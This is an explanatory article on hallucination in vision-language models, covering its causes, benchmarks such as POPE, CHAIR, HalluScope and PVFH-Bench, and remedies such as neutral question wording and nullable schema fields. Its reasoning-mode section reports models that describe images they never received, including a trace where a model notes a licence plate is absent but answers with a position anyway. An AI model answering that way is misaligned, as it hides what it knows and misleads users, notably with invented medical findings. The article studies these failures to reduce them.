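# Neutral questions and image-region citations as remedies for hallucination in vision-language models

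## What vision-language hallucination is and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and scans, and read documents. A VLM sometimes describes something that the image does not contain, such as a fork beside a plate of broccoli. Researchers call this hallucination, and the term covers any statement about an image that the image does not support. Most studies count invented objects because those are the easiest to check, though a model can also get the colour, number or position of a real object wrong.

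### How an image becomes text

A typical VLM, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), has three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The connecting network merges neighbouring patches into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. In the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, four adjacent patches become one such vector, called a visual token (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

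According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and averaging then reduces these to 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so in a wide shot a single token may cover both a teaspoon and part of the tablecloth.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the visual tokens sit in the language model's context alongside the words of the question, like any other token. The language model then writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the visual and text tokens before it.

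This arrangement doesn't force the reply to depend on the picture. Training rewards the right answer, and the question alone is often enough to predict it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) states this formally. Let $v$ be the image, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. The best possible model that uses the image learns $p(a \mid q, v)$, and the best that ignores it learns $p(a \mid q)$. The gap between their training losses equals the information that the image carries about the answer once the question is known. Where that information is small, ignoring the image raises the loss very little. It also matters that the language model has already been trained heavily on text, and that the training data never contain a missing or mismatched image, so the model gets no practice in noticing one.

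For 46% of the questions in that paper's ten domains, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. This count is generous, since five models have five chances to guess. Adding the image raised accuracy by about 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models from late 2025 still described visual details, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, where the model adds details to a picture it was given. But the descriptions read just like descriptions of real pictures, so fluency and detail are not evidence that a model used the image.

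Four of the models also kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six standard benchmarks with no images. Guessable questions would produce the same result, so this is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed, and it beat every frontier model they compared it with on the held-out questions. They also found that GPT-5.1's accuracy without images depended on the prompt's wording. It was lower when they told the model there was no image and asked it to guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image.

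### Three causes

A fabrication can start with misperception. The encoder or the connecting network loses or distorts some detail, so a folded newspaper on someone's lap becomes a magazine in the model's description. Better encoders and higher resolution help prevent these errors.

Hallucination can also come from expectation. Some objects usually appear together in images and captions, so a model can mention one that is missing from the image. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. They then checked which model's predictions agreed with a captioning model's mistakes, to tell expectation from misperception. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot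 and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Captioning models that invented more objects generally made mistakes closer to the language model's.

Li, Du and colleagues found the same pattern in early VLMs in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They used MSCOCO, a large set of photographs in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. About half of the objects the models invented belonged to the ten most frequent kinds in the set.

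The prompt itself can also put an object into the answer. A user who asks "What is the color of the chair?" has told the model that there is a chair. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark called HalluScope to separate this cause from the other two. For each image they prepare four questions. One of their images shows a baseball game with a bat but no cap:

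- "Does the image contain a baseball bat?" (present)
- "Is a statue present in the image?" (absent, and unrelated to the scene)
- "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" (absent, but likely in such a scene)
- "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" (absent, and taken for granted)

A wrong answer about the bat or the statue suggests misperception. If the model gets those right and the cap wrong, expectation is the more likely cause. The logo question concerns the same likely object as the cap question, so expectation affects it too, and only the errors beyond those on the cap question are due to the wording. In the measurements by Khayatan and colleagues, misperception is the smallest of the three causes and the prompt is the most damaging.

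### Presupposition

The question about the logo contains a presupposition, which is something a question or statement takes for granted, while the question about the cap does not. The usual test is to negate a statement and see what it still assumes. "The chair is red" and "The chair is not red" contradict each other, but both assume that there is a chair, so the chair's existence is a presupposition and its color is ordinary content.

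The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates presupposition with "It's the knave that stole the tarts." The sentence implies that the knave did something illegal, but also that there is a knave, that there were tarts and that somebody stole them. Changing "is" to "isn't" removes the claim that the knave is guilty, but the sentence still implies that somebody stole the tarts. Questions carry presuppositions too, which causes problems for a VLM. "Red", "blue" and "not red" are all direct answers to "What colour is the chair?", and each presupposes that there is a chair. If there is no chair, the only truthful response is premise rejection, which means saying that there is no chair instead of answering the question. "Is there a chair?" is an existence question, so the model can truthfully answer "no" if there isn't one.

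### Loftus's eyewitness experiments

The idea that a question can lead someone to report an object that wasn't there comes from research on human memory. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed short films to 490 people in four experiments and questioned them immediately afterwards and again later.

In her first experiment, the question mentioned an object that was in the film. After watching a multiple-car accident, 75 students were asked how fast a car was going "when it ran the stop sign", and another 75 were asked how fast it was going when it "turned right". A few minutes later, 53% of the stop-sign group reported having seen a stop sign, against 35% of the other group. The question may only have refreshed a true memory, so the other three experiments used false presuppositions. Students who had watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class answered a question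 about either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, those asked about four recalled an average of 6.4 people, and those asked about twelve recalled 8.9.

Loftus asked 150 students how fast a white sports car in a film was going on a country road. For half of them, she added "when it passed the barn", although the film had no barn. A week later, 17.3% of that half said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the rest.

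Loftus tested whether merely mentioning a barn could have this effect, without presupposing that there was one. Three groups of 50 people watched a film of a car hitting a baby carriage. One group answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film as described ("Did you see a barn in the film?"). Another answered questions that presupposed those things ("Did you see a station wagon parked in front of the barn?"), and a control group answered neither kind. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions. The control group wrongly said yes 8.4% of the time, the direct group 15.6% and the false-presupposition group 29.2%. The false-presupposition group differed significantly from both other groups, but the direct group did not differ significantly from the control group. With groups of this size, merely mentioning an object could still have a small effect, but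 presupposing it had a considerably larger one.

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses Loftus's experiments with witnesses as the starting point for a test of VLMs. The parallel is limited because Loftus's witnesses answered from memory, and on her account the question altered that memory. A VLM has the visual tokens in its context the whole time it writes, so its errors can't be explained by the image fading from memory.

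### Counting invented objects

Researchers count fabricated objects mainly by asking the model about particular objects, or by letting it write freely and checking what it mentions against the image.

Li and colleagues introduced the standard form of existence polling, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). They took 500 MSCOCO images and wrote six questions for each, all of the type "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects come in three grades of difficulty:

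- *random*: any object that is not in the image;
- *popular*: the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection but missing from this image;
- *adversarial*: the objects that most often accompany what is in the image but are missing from it.

Accuracy on POPE depends on how the absent objects are chosen. InstructBLIP, the best of the 2023 models in the original test, answered 88.7% of questions correctly with random absent objects, 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones. How often a model says yes also helps explain its score. MultiModal-GPT said yes to almost every question and so scored 50%, which is no better than guessing, since the correct answer is yes for half the questions. POPE is still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) keeps the 500 images and six questions per image, and adds an instruction to answer yes or no.

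For free descriptions the usual measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues. A program picks out the MSCOCO objects that a caption mentions, with the help of a list of synonyms, and compares them with the objects that people recorded for the image. The per-object version is

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

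One model captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but there was no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions (a person, a phone and a bench) is hallucinated, so its CHAIR_i score is 1/3. A lower score means less hallucination.

A model can lower its CHAIR_i by saying less. If people have labelled five objects in an image and the caption names two of them and invents none, CHAIR_i is a perfect 0, even though the caption omits the other three. Any claim that a remedy reduces fabrication in captions therefore also needs a figure for object coverage, the share of labelled objects that the caption mentions, which is 0.4 in this example. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports coverage as recall, to make sure that a drop in invented objects does not come from leaving content out.

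Both methods have flaws. CHAIR_i changes with the wording of the instruction. For LLaVA, an early open model, it rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when Li and colleagues replaced "Generate a short caption of the image" with "Provide a brief description of the given image", and the captions got about 40% longer. POPE looked much steadier in their comparison, but LLaVA is a weak test of this because it says yes to nearly every question, so its score would barely change however the questions were phrased.

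Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, raise a different worry about polling, that it is an untested proxy for what models write when nobody asks about a particular object. "Untested" is a little strong, since Li and colleagues compared the two for a pair of 2023 models. Of roughly 2,700 objects the models had said were absent, only 5 appeared in their captions. Geigle and colleagues also point out that most VLMs have trained on MSCOCO data, which probably makes every score on those images too favourable.

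### Judge models

A program can grade yes-or-no answers by matching words, but this doesn't work for free-form replies to a question that assumes an absent chair is in the image. Researchers give such replies to a judge model, a language model instructed to decide whether the reply rejects the false premise or goes along with it. Khayatan and colleagues grade replies to their presupposition questions this way, as do Wang and colleagues, who also compared their judge with a human grader. On a sample of 200 replies, the two agreed 95.5% of the time, and 92% of the time on the hardest type of question.

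That is good agreement, but a single model's score can still be quite inaccurate. When Wang and colleagues had a second judge regrade everything, the score of Seed-2.0-Lite, a ByteDance model, on the hardest questions dropped from 68.6% to 54.3%. This model often gave hybrid replies, in which it said the object was absent and then gave a position for it or for a lookalike. The two judges used the same criteria but often disagreed on whether such replies counted as premise rejection.

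### Overlap between boxes

When a model points to a region of an image, it usually gives a bounding box, a rectangle described by two opposite corners. Many VLMs write the coordinates as ordinary text, as Geigle and colleagues note. To score such a box, researchers compare it with a reference box that a person has drawn, using intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of box A} + \text{area of box B} - \text{area of overlap}}$$

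Suppose the reference box is [100, 100, 300, 300] and the model's box is [200, 100, 400, 300], listing the left, top, right and bottom edges in order. Each box measures 200 by 200, or 40,000 square units. They overlap from 200 to 300 across and from 100 to 300 down, an area of 20,000. Together they cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 20,000 = 60,000, so the IoU is 20,000/60,000, or 0.33. The usual threshold for a match is 0.5, so the model's box fails even though it covers half of the target. A box of the correct size and vertical position would pass if it were off by at most 66 units sideways, about a third of its width.

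IoU measures only location. A model can give a correct answer but cite the wrong box, an error called attribution hallucination. The strict attributed accuracy score counts only cases in which both the answer and the box are right.

Two remedies for fabrication need no retraining. The simpler one is to word the question so that it assumes nothing about the image and allows "absent" and "cannot tell" as answers. The other is to ask the model to point to the part of the image that supports each claim, so that a person or a program can check it.

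## How a false presupposition produces a fabricated answer

A VLM can correctly say that an object is absent when asked about it directly, then describe the same object when a question assumes it is there. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often this happens by asking several questions about each image. HalluScope uses absent objects that would be likely in the scene, while PVFH-Bench uses absent objects that look like something in the image.

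### Likely objects that are absent

HalluScope's questions concern three objects per photograph, like the bat, the unrelated statue and the likely but absent cap in the baseball example. To choose them, Khayatan and colleagues establish what the photograph contains. They take candidate objects from MSCOCO's human labels or from an object detector, and check each one with Grounding DINO, a model that locates a named object in an image and returns a confidence score. They treat the object as absent if the model returns no score, and as present if the score is above 0.6. If the score is 0.6 or lower, they give Qwen2-VL-7B the cropped region and a description of the whole image, and ask whether the object is there. In one photograph, Grounding DINO identified a shopping bag as a "handbag" with a score of 0.598, and Qwen2-VL-7B correctly rejected the label.

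To find the likely object, they use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two objects appear in the same photograph with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

$P(a)$ is the share of photographs that contain object $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both objects. Suppose caps appear in 5% of photographs, bats in 4%, and both together in 2%. If caps and bats appeared independently, both would be in only 0.2% of photographs. The actual share is 10 times that, so the PMI is high.

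For each candidate, Khayatan and colleagues add up its positive PMI values with everything in the photograph, then choose the highest-ranked candidate that is absent. In the baseball photograph, "baseball player" ranked first, but the picture included one, so they took the cap, which ranked second. The present object is the bat, which has the highest PMI with the cap of anything in the photograph. They draw the unrelated object, a statue, at random from everything that isn't in the image.

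Templates supply the three existence questions, and GPT-5-mini writes the question that presupposes the absent object. The benchmark has about 3,000 images with objects from the human labels and another 3,000 with objects from the detector. On the human-labelled objects, Khayatan and colleagues found these percentages of correct replies, where a correct reply in the last column is one that rejects the premise:

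| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Likely absent object | Likely absent object, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 95.6% on the first two columns. Its score drops 14 points when the absent object is a likely one, and a further 17 when the question presupposes that object. For LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the five models, the corresponding drops are 38 and 48 points.

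The presupposition in the prompt therefore causes a larger loss than expectation in four of the five models, although for Molmo the two losses are nearly equal (30 and 32 points). InternVL3.5 is the exception on these objects, losing 31 points to expectation and another 23 to the presupposition.

The last two columns also differ in answer format. Every existence question ends with "Please just answer yes or no", so guessing gets about half of them right. The presupposition questions are open-ended, and a model that never rejects the premise can score close to zero. Some of the gap may therefore come from the format rather than the presupposition.

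The grading probably errs in the other direction, so real rejections may be rarer than the last column suggests. Khayatan and colleagues tell their judge model to decide whether the reply indicates that the object is present, and to answer no if the reply is ambiguous or doesn't mention the object. A reply that names a team logo without mentioning the cap could therefore count as a rejection.

Qwen2-VL-7B does best on existence questions about likely absent objects, but this may be partly because it was used to help decide which objects were absent.

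All five models are small and open, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Khayatan and colleagues also fine-tune two of them to reject false premises, but the table shows results for the models as released.

### Lookalikes

Wang and colleagues built PVFH-Bench from 258 MSCOCO photographs. For each one, they had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus name a clearly visible object and a different kind of object that a person could mistake it for at a glance. The lookalike must not appear anywhere in the image. One photograph shows a person on a bench with a folded newspaper, and the lookalike is a magazine. Each photograph then gets four questions:

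- an existence question about the real object ("Is the newspaper in the image?");
- an existence question about the lookalike ("Is the magazine in the image?");
- a position question about an ordinary absent object, which resembles nothing in particular in the picture;
- a position question about the lookalike ("Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?").

The position questions come from eight templates. Each template offers two answers, such as left or right, and neither answer allows for the object being absent.

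Wang and colleagues report average accuracies of 97.4%, 77.8%, 72.8% and 43.5% on the four questions, in that order. Their paper presents these as results for ten models, but the averages actually pool fifteen runs, because five of the models also ran in reasoning mode. In this mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Averaging the per-model scores of Wang and colleagues separately gives:

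| Question | Ten models, no reasoning | Five models, no reasoning | Same five, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real object: does it exist? | 97.2 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Lookalike: does it exist? | 76.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary absent object: where is it? | 71.9 | 84.7 | 74.4 |
| Lookalike: where is it? | 45.2 | 60.9 | 40.2 |

Without reasoning, the ten models wrongly accept a lookalike 24% of the time when asked whether it exists, and accept a false premise about an ordinary absent object 28% of the time. When the false premise is about a lookalike, they fail 55% of the time, slightly more than the sum of those two rates. So the resemblance and the presupposition each contribute to the errors, even when they occur together.

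Models vary widely in how often they reject a false premise. On the position questions about lookalikes, Qwen3.5-Plus, run without reasoning, rejected the premise 74.8% of the time, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, did so for only 5 of the 258 images (1.9%).

Qwen3.5-Plus chose the lookalike objects and labeled them absent, yet it got a fifth of the existence questions about them wrong. Its role in building the benchmark may have helped it relative to the other models. Wang and colleagues point out that it stayed in first place when a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, regraded the replies. This rules out bias in the original judge, which was also a Qwen model, but not an advantage from having picked the objects.

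Mislabeled images can't explain much of the failure. In a hand-checked sample, 41 of 43 objects marked as present were present, and 113 of 114 marked as absent were absent, though only one person did the labeling for the study. The choice of judge doesn't explain the main contrast either. In the ten runs without reasoning, replacing an ordinary absent object with a lookalike lowers accuracy on position questions by 27 points under the original judge and 28 under the second.

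The image set is small, so a single model's score of around 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and differences of a few points between models mean little. Wang and colleagues tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. They also took all their false premises from two-choice position questions, though people phrase misleading questions in many other ways.

### Reasoning mode makes it worse

In PVFH-Bench, models were worse at noticing that an object was missing when they reasoned step by step before answering. Across the five models, accuracy on position questions about lookalikes fell from 60.9% to 40.2%. It fell for every model, and Qwen3.5-Plus dropped from 74.8% to 36.8%.

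With reasoning, the models' average score on existence questions about lookalikes rose slightly, from 79.3% to 81.2%, so reasoning did not make them worse at judging what was in the image. It made their answers worse only when the question presupposed something false.

For the two Qwen3-VL models, "reasoning mode" means a separately trained version, so their results could reflect other differences in training. The drop doesn't depend on those two models, though, because the average for the other three (ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite and Seed-2.0-Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus) fell from 62.8% to 38.8%.

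A more serious weakness is that the second judge regraded only the runs without reasoning. The two judges differed by 14 points on Seed-2.0-Lite's replies about lookalikes, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues reproduce two of Qwen3.5-Plus's reasoning traces, the text that the model writes before its answer. In the first, the question is whether the magazine is mainly in the upper or lower half of the image. The model finds a person on a bench holding folded paper and writes that it looks like "a newspaper or a large magazine." It then assumes that the paper is a magazine, compares its position on the person's lap with the middle of the image, and answers that the magazine is mainly in the lower half. That position is correct for the newspaper, but the model had two possible names for the object and wrongly kept the one in the question.

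The other question asks whether the license plate is to the left or the right of the street sign. This time the model concludes that there is no license plate in the image, but then writes "But I have to answer the question" and looks for something the user might have mistaken for one. It reasons that the answer would be "right" if the user means the "For Rent" sign and "left" if the user means the "Chapman Court" sign. Its final answer is that the license plate is to the right of the street sign, with no mention that the plate doesn't exist. A person who sees only this answer can't tell that the model had already rejected the premise.

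In the magazine trace, the model never checks whether the object exists, while in the license plate trace it checks, gets the right result and answers the question anyway.

In the reasoning runs, more than two thirds of the errors on position questions about lookalikes were on images where the same model had answered the existence question correctly, which is compatible with both types of failure. This finding is also the reason for asking about existence first. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the traces of these errors by cause. Most often, the vision-language model had used the real object as evidence for the absent one, as in the magazine trace. Less often, it had assumed that the object existed without citing anything visible.

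The models wrote longer reasoning traces for questions with false premises but still answered them least accurately. Wang and colleagues ran the two Seed models at several levels of reasoning effort, from minimal to high, and found no steady improvement.

They also looked for signs of the error inside a model. In 50 pairs of replies, they measured the model's attention to the part of the image containing the real object. While the model was writing its answer, attention per token was 17% higher for the position question than for the existence question. The standard deviation of the measurements was about ten times that difference, so this is weak evidence.

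The traces also need some caution, because what a model writes before its answer may not be what caused the answer. Asadi and colleagues found that models write equally convincing visual reasoning about images they were never given.

### Overstated numbers

A question can also presuppose something false about objects that are present, such as how many there are. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked models to "Describe the four waterlilies" in an image with only three. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro.

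For every image, they first asked the model to count the objects shown, with questions such as "How many waterlilies are there in the image?" They kept only the images for which the model counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe one to five more objects than there were, and recorded an error if it accepted the false number. Because the model had already counted the same objects correctly, these errors are hard to attribute to poor counting.

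The models followed the prompt's overstated count more often when the image contained more objects. With two to four objects, they usually gave the true number and followed the prompt in roughly 20–40% of cases, mostly when it was off by just one. With more than four, they followed it in up to 80–90% of cases, and the size of the overstatement no longer mattered much; for example, one model described fifty-nine cats in an image of nine.

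Rudman and colleagues suspected that the models followed the misleading prompt more often for larger counts because they were less confident in those counts. To test this, they measured the probability that each model assigned to the true count when asked directly. In Qwen2-VL, this probability was high for up to four objects and fell from five onwards, and the other two models showed similar trends. Confidence explains only part of the pattern, however, because the correlation between this probability and the model's behavior under the misleading prompt was moderate for Qwen2-VL (0.37) and Janus-Pro (0.46) but only 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision.

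Rudman and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible for the false answers. Attention heads are small components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, which removes the information specific to the prompt. They ranked the heads by how many answers changed from the false number to the true one, then disabled the top-ranked heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models.

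The share of replies that repeated the false number fell from 42.6% to 1.4% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 56.5% to 3.2% in Qwen2-VL and from 64.1% to 10.2% in Janus-Pro. The share that gave the true number rose to between 71% and 78%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers reduced the errors by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

Rudman and colleagues describe this as a reduction of "at least 40%". That fits their results if it means percentage points, since the smallest fall was 41 points. As a share of the original errors, the reduction was between 84% and 97%.

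With these heads disabled, the models' accuracy on ordinary counting questions fell by about a point at most, and in LLaVA-OneVision it rose by four points. On POPE, whose existence questions presuppose nothing, accuracy changed by no more than a point. The heads seem to matter much more for copying a claim from the prompt than for recognizing objects.

Disabling the same heads also made the models follow false colors less often. Given a prompt such as "Describe the purple banana" and a picture of a yellow one, LLaVA-OneVision followed the false color 99.0% of the time with the heads active and 4.8% with them disabled. The rate fell from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro. The researchers had picked the heads using only counting prompts, so this is good evidence that the heads do more than handle numbers. Just over half of the color errors remained in Janus-Pro,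 so other parts of the model must also contribute.

The location of the heads suggests that the error begins in the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but are built on the same language model, and the two most influential heads are the same in both. Many influential heads are also in the first layer, which Rudman and colleagues take to mean that the false number enters the computation before the model has done much to combine text with image.

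People who can use a model only through a company's website or API cannot disable its attention heads, so this result is more useful as an explanation than as a remedy. Rudman and colleagues also warn that it may not carry over to much larger models, and that disabling one head can change how others behave.

In both their experiment and PVFH-Bench, a model that can answer the direct question correctly still accepts a false premise. This happens more often when the visual evidence is less clear, either because there are many objects to count or because one object resembles another.

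### When there is no image

Visual evidence is weakest when there is no image. The question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" presupposes both an X-ray and a visible fracture. If the upload failed, the model received neither, and the truthful reply is that there is no image.

Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes an image that it never received, without expressing any doubt. To measure how often this happens, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions with ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to the models as text only. GPT-5, acting as judge, then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is

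$$\text{mirage rate} = 100\% - \text{share of replies that mention the missing image or express uncertainty}$$

This rate is the average of more than 60% mentioned earlier. The replies can be very specific. When asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that it was a Texas plate. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical details that were correct for the tissue it named.

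To see which images models invent, Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. They told the model that an image was attached when none was. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common results, but diseases taken together were much more common. Many of the diseases were urgent, such as heart attack and melanoma.

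The wording around the question greatly affected the mirage rate. Adding an instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Like the questions, this instruction presupposes that there is visual evidence, even though it sounds like a safeguard. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate greatly. Models pointed out a missing image more often in their makers' own chat apps than through the programming interface, but this line was enough to bring the apps to similar rates.

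If a false assumption about an image causes mirages, telling the model the truth should reduce them. The comparison mentioned earlier comes close to testing this. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the prompt told it to guess than when it could assume an image was present.

Asadi and colleagues found this difference on all three benchmarks they used. On the benchmark with 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher with the assumed image in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and equal in 2. They infer that the model uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes an image, and reasons more cautiously from the text when it is explicitly guessing.

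That is possible, but they tested only one model this way, and the prompt that told it to guess also asked for a reason, which could itself affect the answers. More importantly, they counted correct answers to mostly multiple-choice questions, not invented descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show whether admitting that the image is missing reduces fabrication. It does show that a model can score higher when it assumes an image is present, so accuracy is a poor way to detect this problem.

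### Filling in the likeliest image

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers an explanation of what a model does when the image is missing. As mentioned earlier, training never covers missing or mismatched images, so nothing in it determines how the model should reply to one. Suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question. Then

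$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv \approx p(a \mid q, v^\star)$$

The left side is the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ with no image. On the right, $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is how likely image $v$ is to accompany the question, based on the training data, and $v^\star$ is the most likely image. The approximation holds when one type of image is much more likely than the rest. In effect, the model answers as if it were looking at the most typical image for that question.

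This would account for the urgent diagnoses. People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so the typical image that goes with a request for a diagnosis shows a disease. The paper proves that the usual training objective leaves these replies undetermined, but it only assumes that models produce them according to the formula.

The same paper measured how ten open models respond to a black image, a wrong image of the right kind (such as someone else's chest X-ray) and an image of a different kind. Across all three, individual models answered as if the image supported the question between 45% and 88% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the lowest rate, did so for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images of the right kind and 24% of images of a different kind.

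These rates are probably too high, because only about 60% of the replies that the judge had marked as mirages were mirages in a hand-checked sample. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the overall rate fell from 45% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 28% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Instructing the 7-billion-parameter model to answer directly doubled its rate from 45% to 90% on a separate set of questions.

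Retraining experiments in the paper support the idea that missing training examples are to blame. All of them used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the rate before retraining was 45%:

- With more examples of questions and matching images, the rate rose to 96%.
- With black images and the instruction to decline added, the model stopped inventing answers for black images but still did so for 92% of wrong images.
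- With black images and both kinds of wrong image added, the overall rate fell to 6%.
- With unanswerable questions about matching images instead, it stayed at 77%.

The training carried over only partly to other kinds of bad input. Training on black images didn't help with wrong ones, but training on both kinds of wrong image, without any black ones, cut the rate for black images from 72% to 22%. The version with the 6% rate also refused to answer 22% of questions whose image was good. These results fit the claim that training leaves the reply undetermined, but they don't show whether an untrained model fills in a typical image. The paper also cites Ben-Levi and colleagues (2026), who studied the models' internal activity and proposed two mechanisms. One is a spurious internal image, which resembles the filling-in account, and the other is bias from the text alone, which needs no imagined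 picture.

Neither the paper nor Asadi and colleagues apply the filling-in account to false premises about real images, but it extends to them fairly naturally. A question about the logo on a baseball cap usually accompanies a picture with a cap in it. The expectation of a cap has more influence when the image is ambiguous, because a clear image can override it. This would explain why lookalikes and large counts cause so many errors. The account can't explain the license plate trace, where the model wrote that there was no plate but then gave a position because the question asked for one.

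## How to write a question that does not presuppose its answer

A neutral question does not presuppose or suggest its answer, and it allows "absent" and "cannot tell" as replies. Ordinary questions are often not neutral. Two people looking at the same photograph can talk about "the cap" because both can see whether there is one, but a VLM may take the phrase as evidence that the picture contains a cap.

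### Ways a prompt pushes an answer

| Fault | Wording that pushes an answer | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description | "What type is the fracture?" | "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?" |
| Stated count | "Describe the four waterlilies." | "How many waterlilies are there, if any? Describe each one." |
| Tag question | "The valve is closed, isn't it?" | "Is there a valve? If so, is it open or closed, or can't you tell?" |
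| Forced choice | "Is the magazine in the upper half or the lower half?" | "Is there a magazine in the upper half, in the lower half, across the middle, or nowhere? You can also answer 'cannot tell'." |
| Required field | `crack_length_mm`: a number | `crack_present`: "yes", "no" or "cannot tell"; then `crack_length_mm`: a number or null |
| Insistence | "What time is it on the clock? You must give a time." | "What time is it on the clock? If there is no clock or you can't read it, say so." |

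A question about "the fracture" refers to a particular fracture, so any direct answer accepts that there is one. Possessives ("the patient's fracture") and questions with "which" have the same effect. Even a question about whether something is present can contain the definite article. Wang and colleagues ask "Is the magazine in the image?", which suggests that the user has a particular magazine in mind. "Is there a magazine in the image?" avoids this. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two wordings, so the difference may not matter to a model, but the second is no harder to write.

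Words such as "both" and "the other" state a count just as "four" does. "How many" is safer because zero is a possible answer, and adding "if any" makes that obvious.

A tag question such as "The valve is closed, isn't it?" does not presuppose that the valve is closed, because "No, it's open" answers it directly. But the user has shown which answer they expect, and the model only has to agree. "Isn't the valve closed?" has the same problem.

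Other forced choices in PVFH-Bench ask whether an absent object is larger or smaller than a real one, or closer to the camera or farther away. Adding "neither" as an option only partly fixes a forced choice. If a question asks which side of the image a magazine is on, "neither" could mean that the magazine lies across the middle or that there is no magazine, so each case needs its own option.

Required fields are a problem mostly in software. A program that reads a model's replies often needs them in JSON, a text format made of named fields, so the developer supplies a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each can hold. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature makes the reply match the schema, so the model can't leave out a required field. If `crack_length_mm` is a required number, the model has to write a number even when the photograph shows no crack. A required text field is less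 strict because the model can write "none", but the schema doesn't indicate that it can.

The fix is to let the field hold null, the JSON value for "nothing here", and to put a field before it that records whether a crack is present. The presence field comes first because the model writes the fields in order, and each depends on what it has already written. Structured Outputs flags safety refusals separately, but the absence of a crack isn't a safety matter, so the schema needs its own way to record it.

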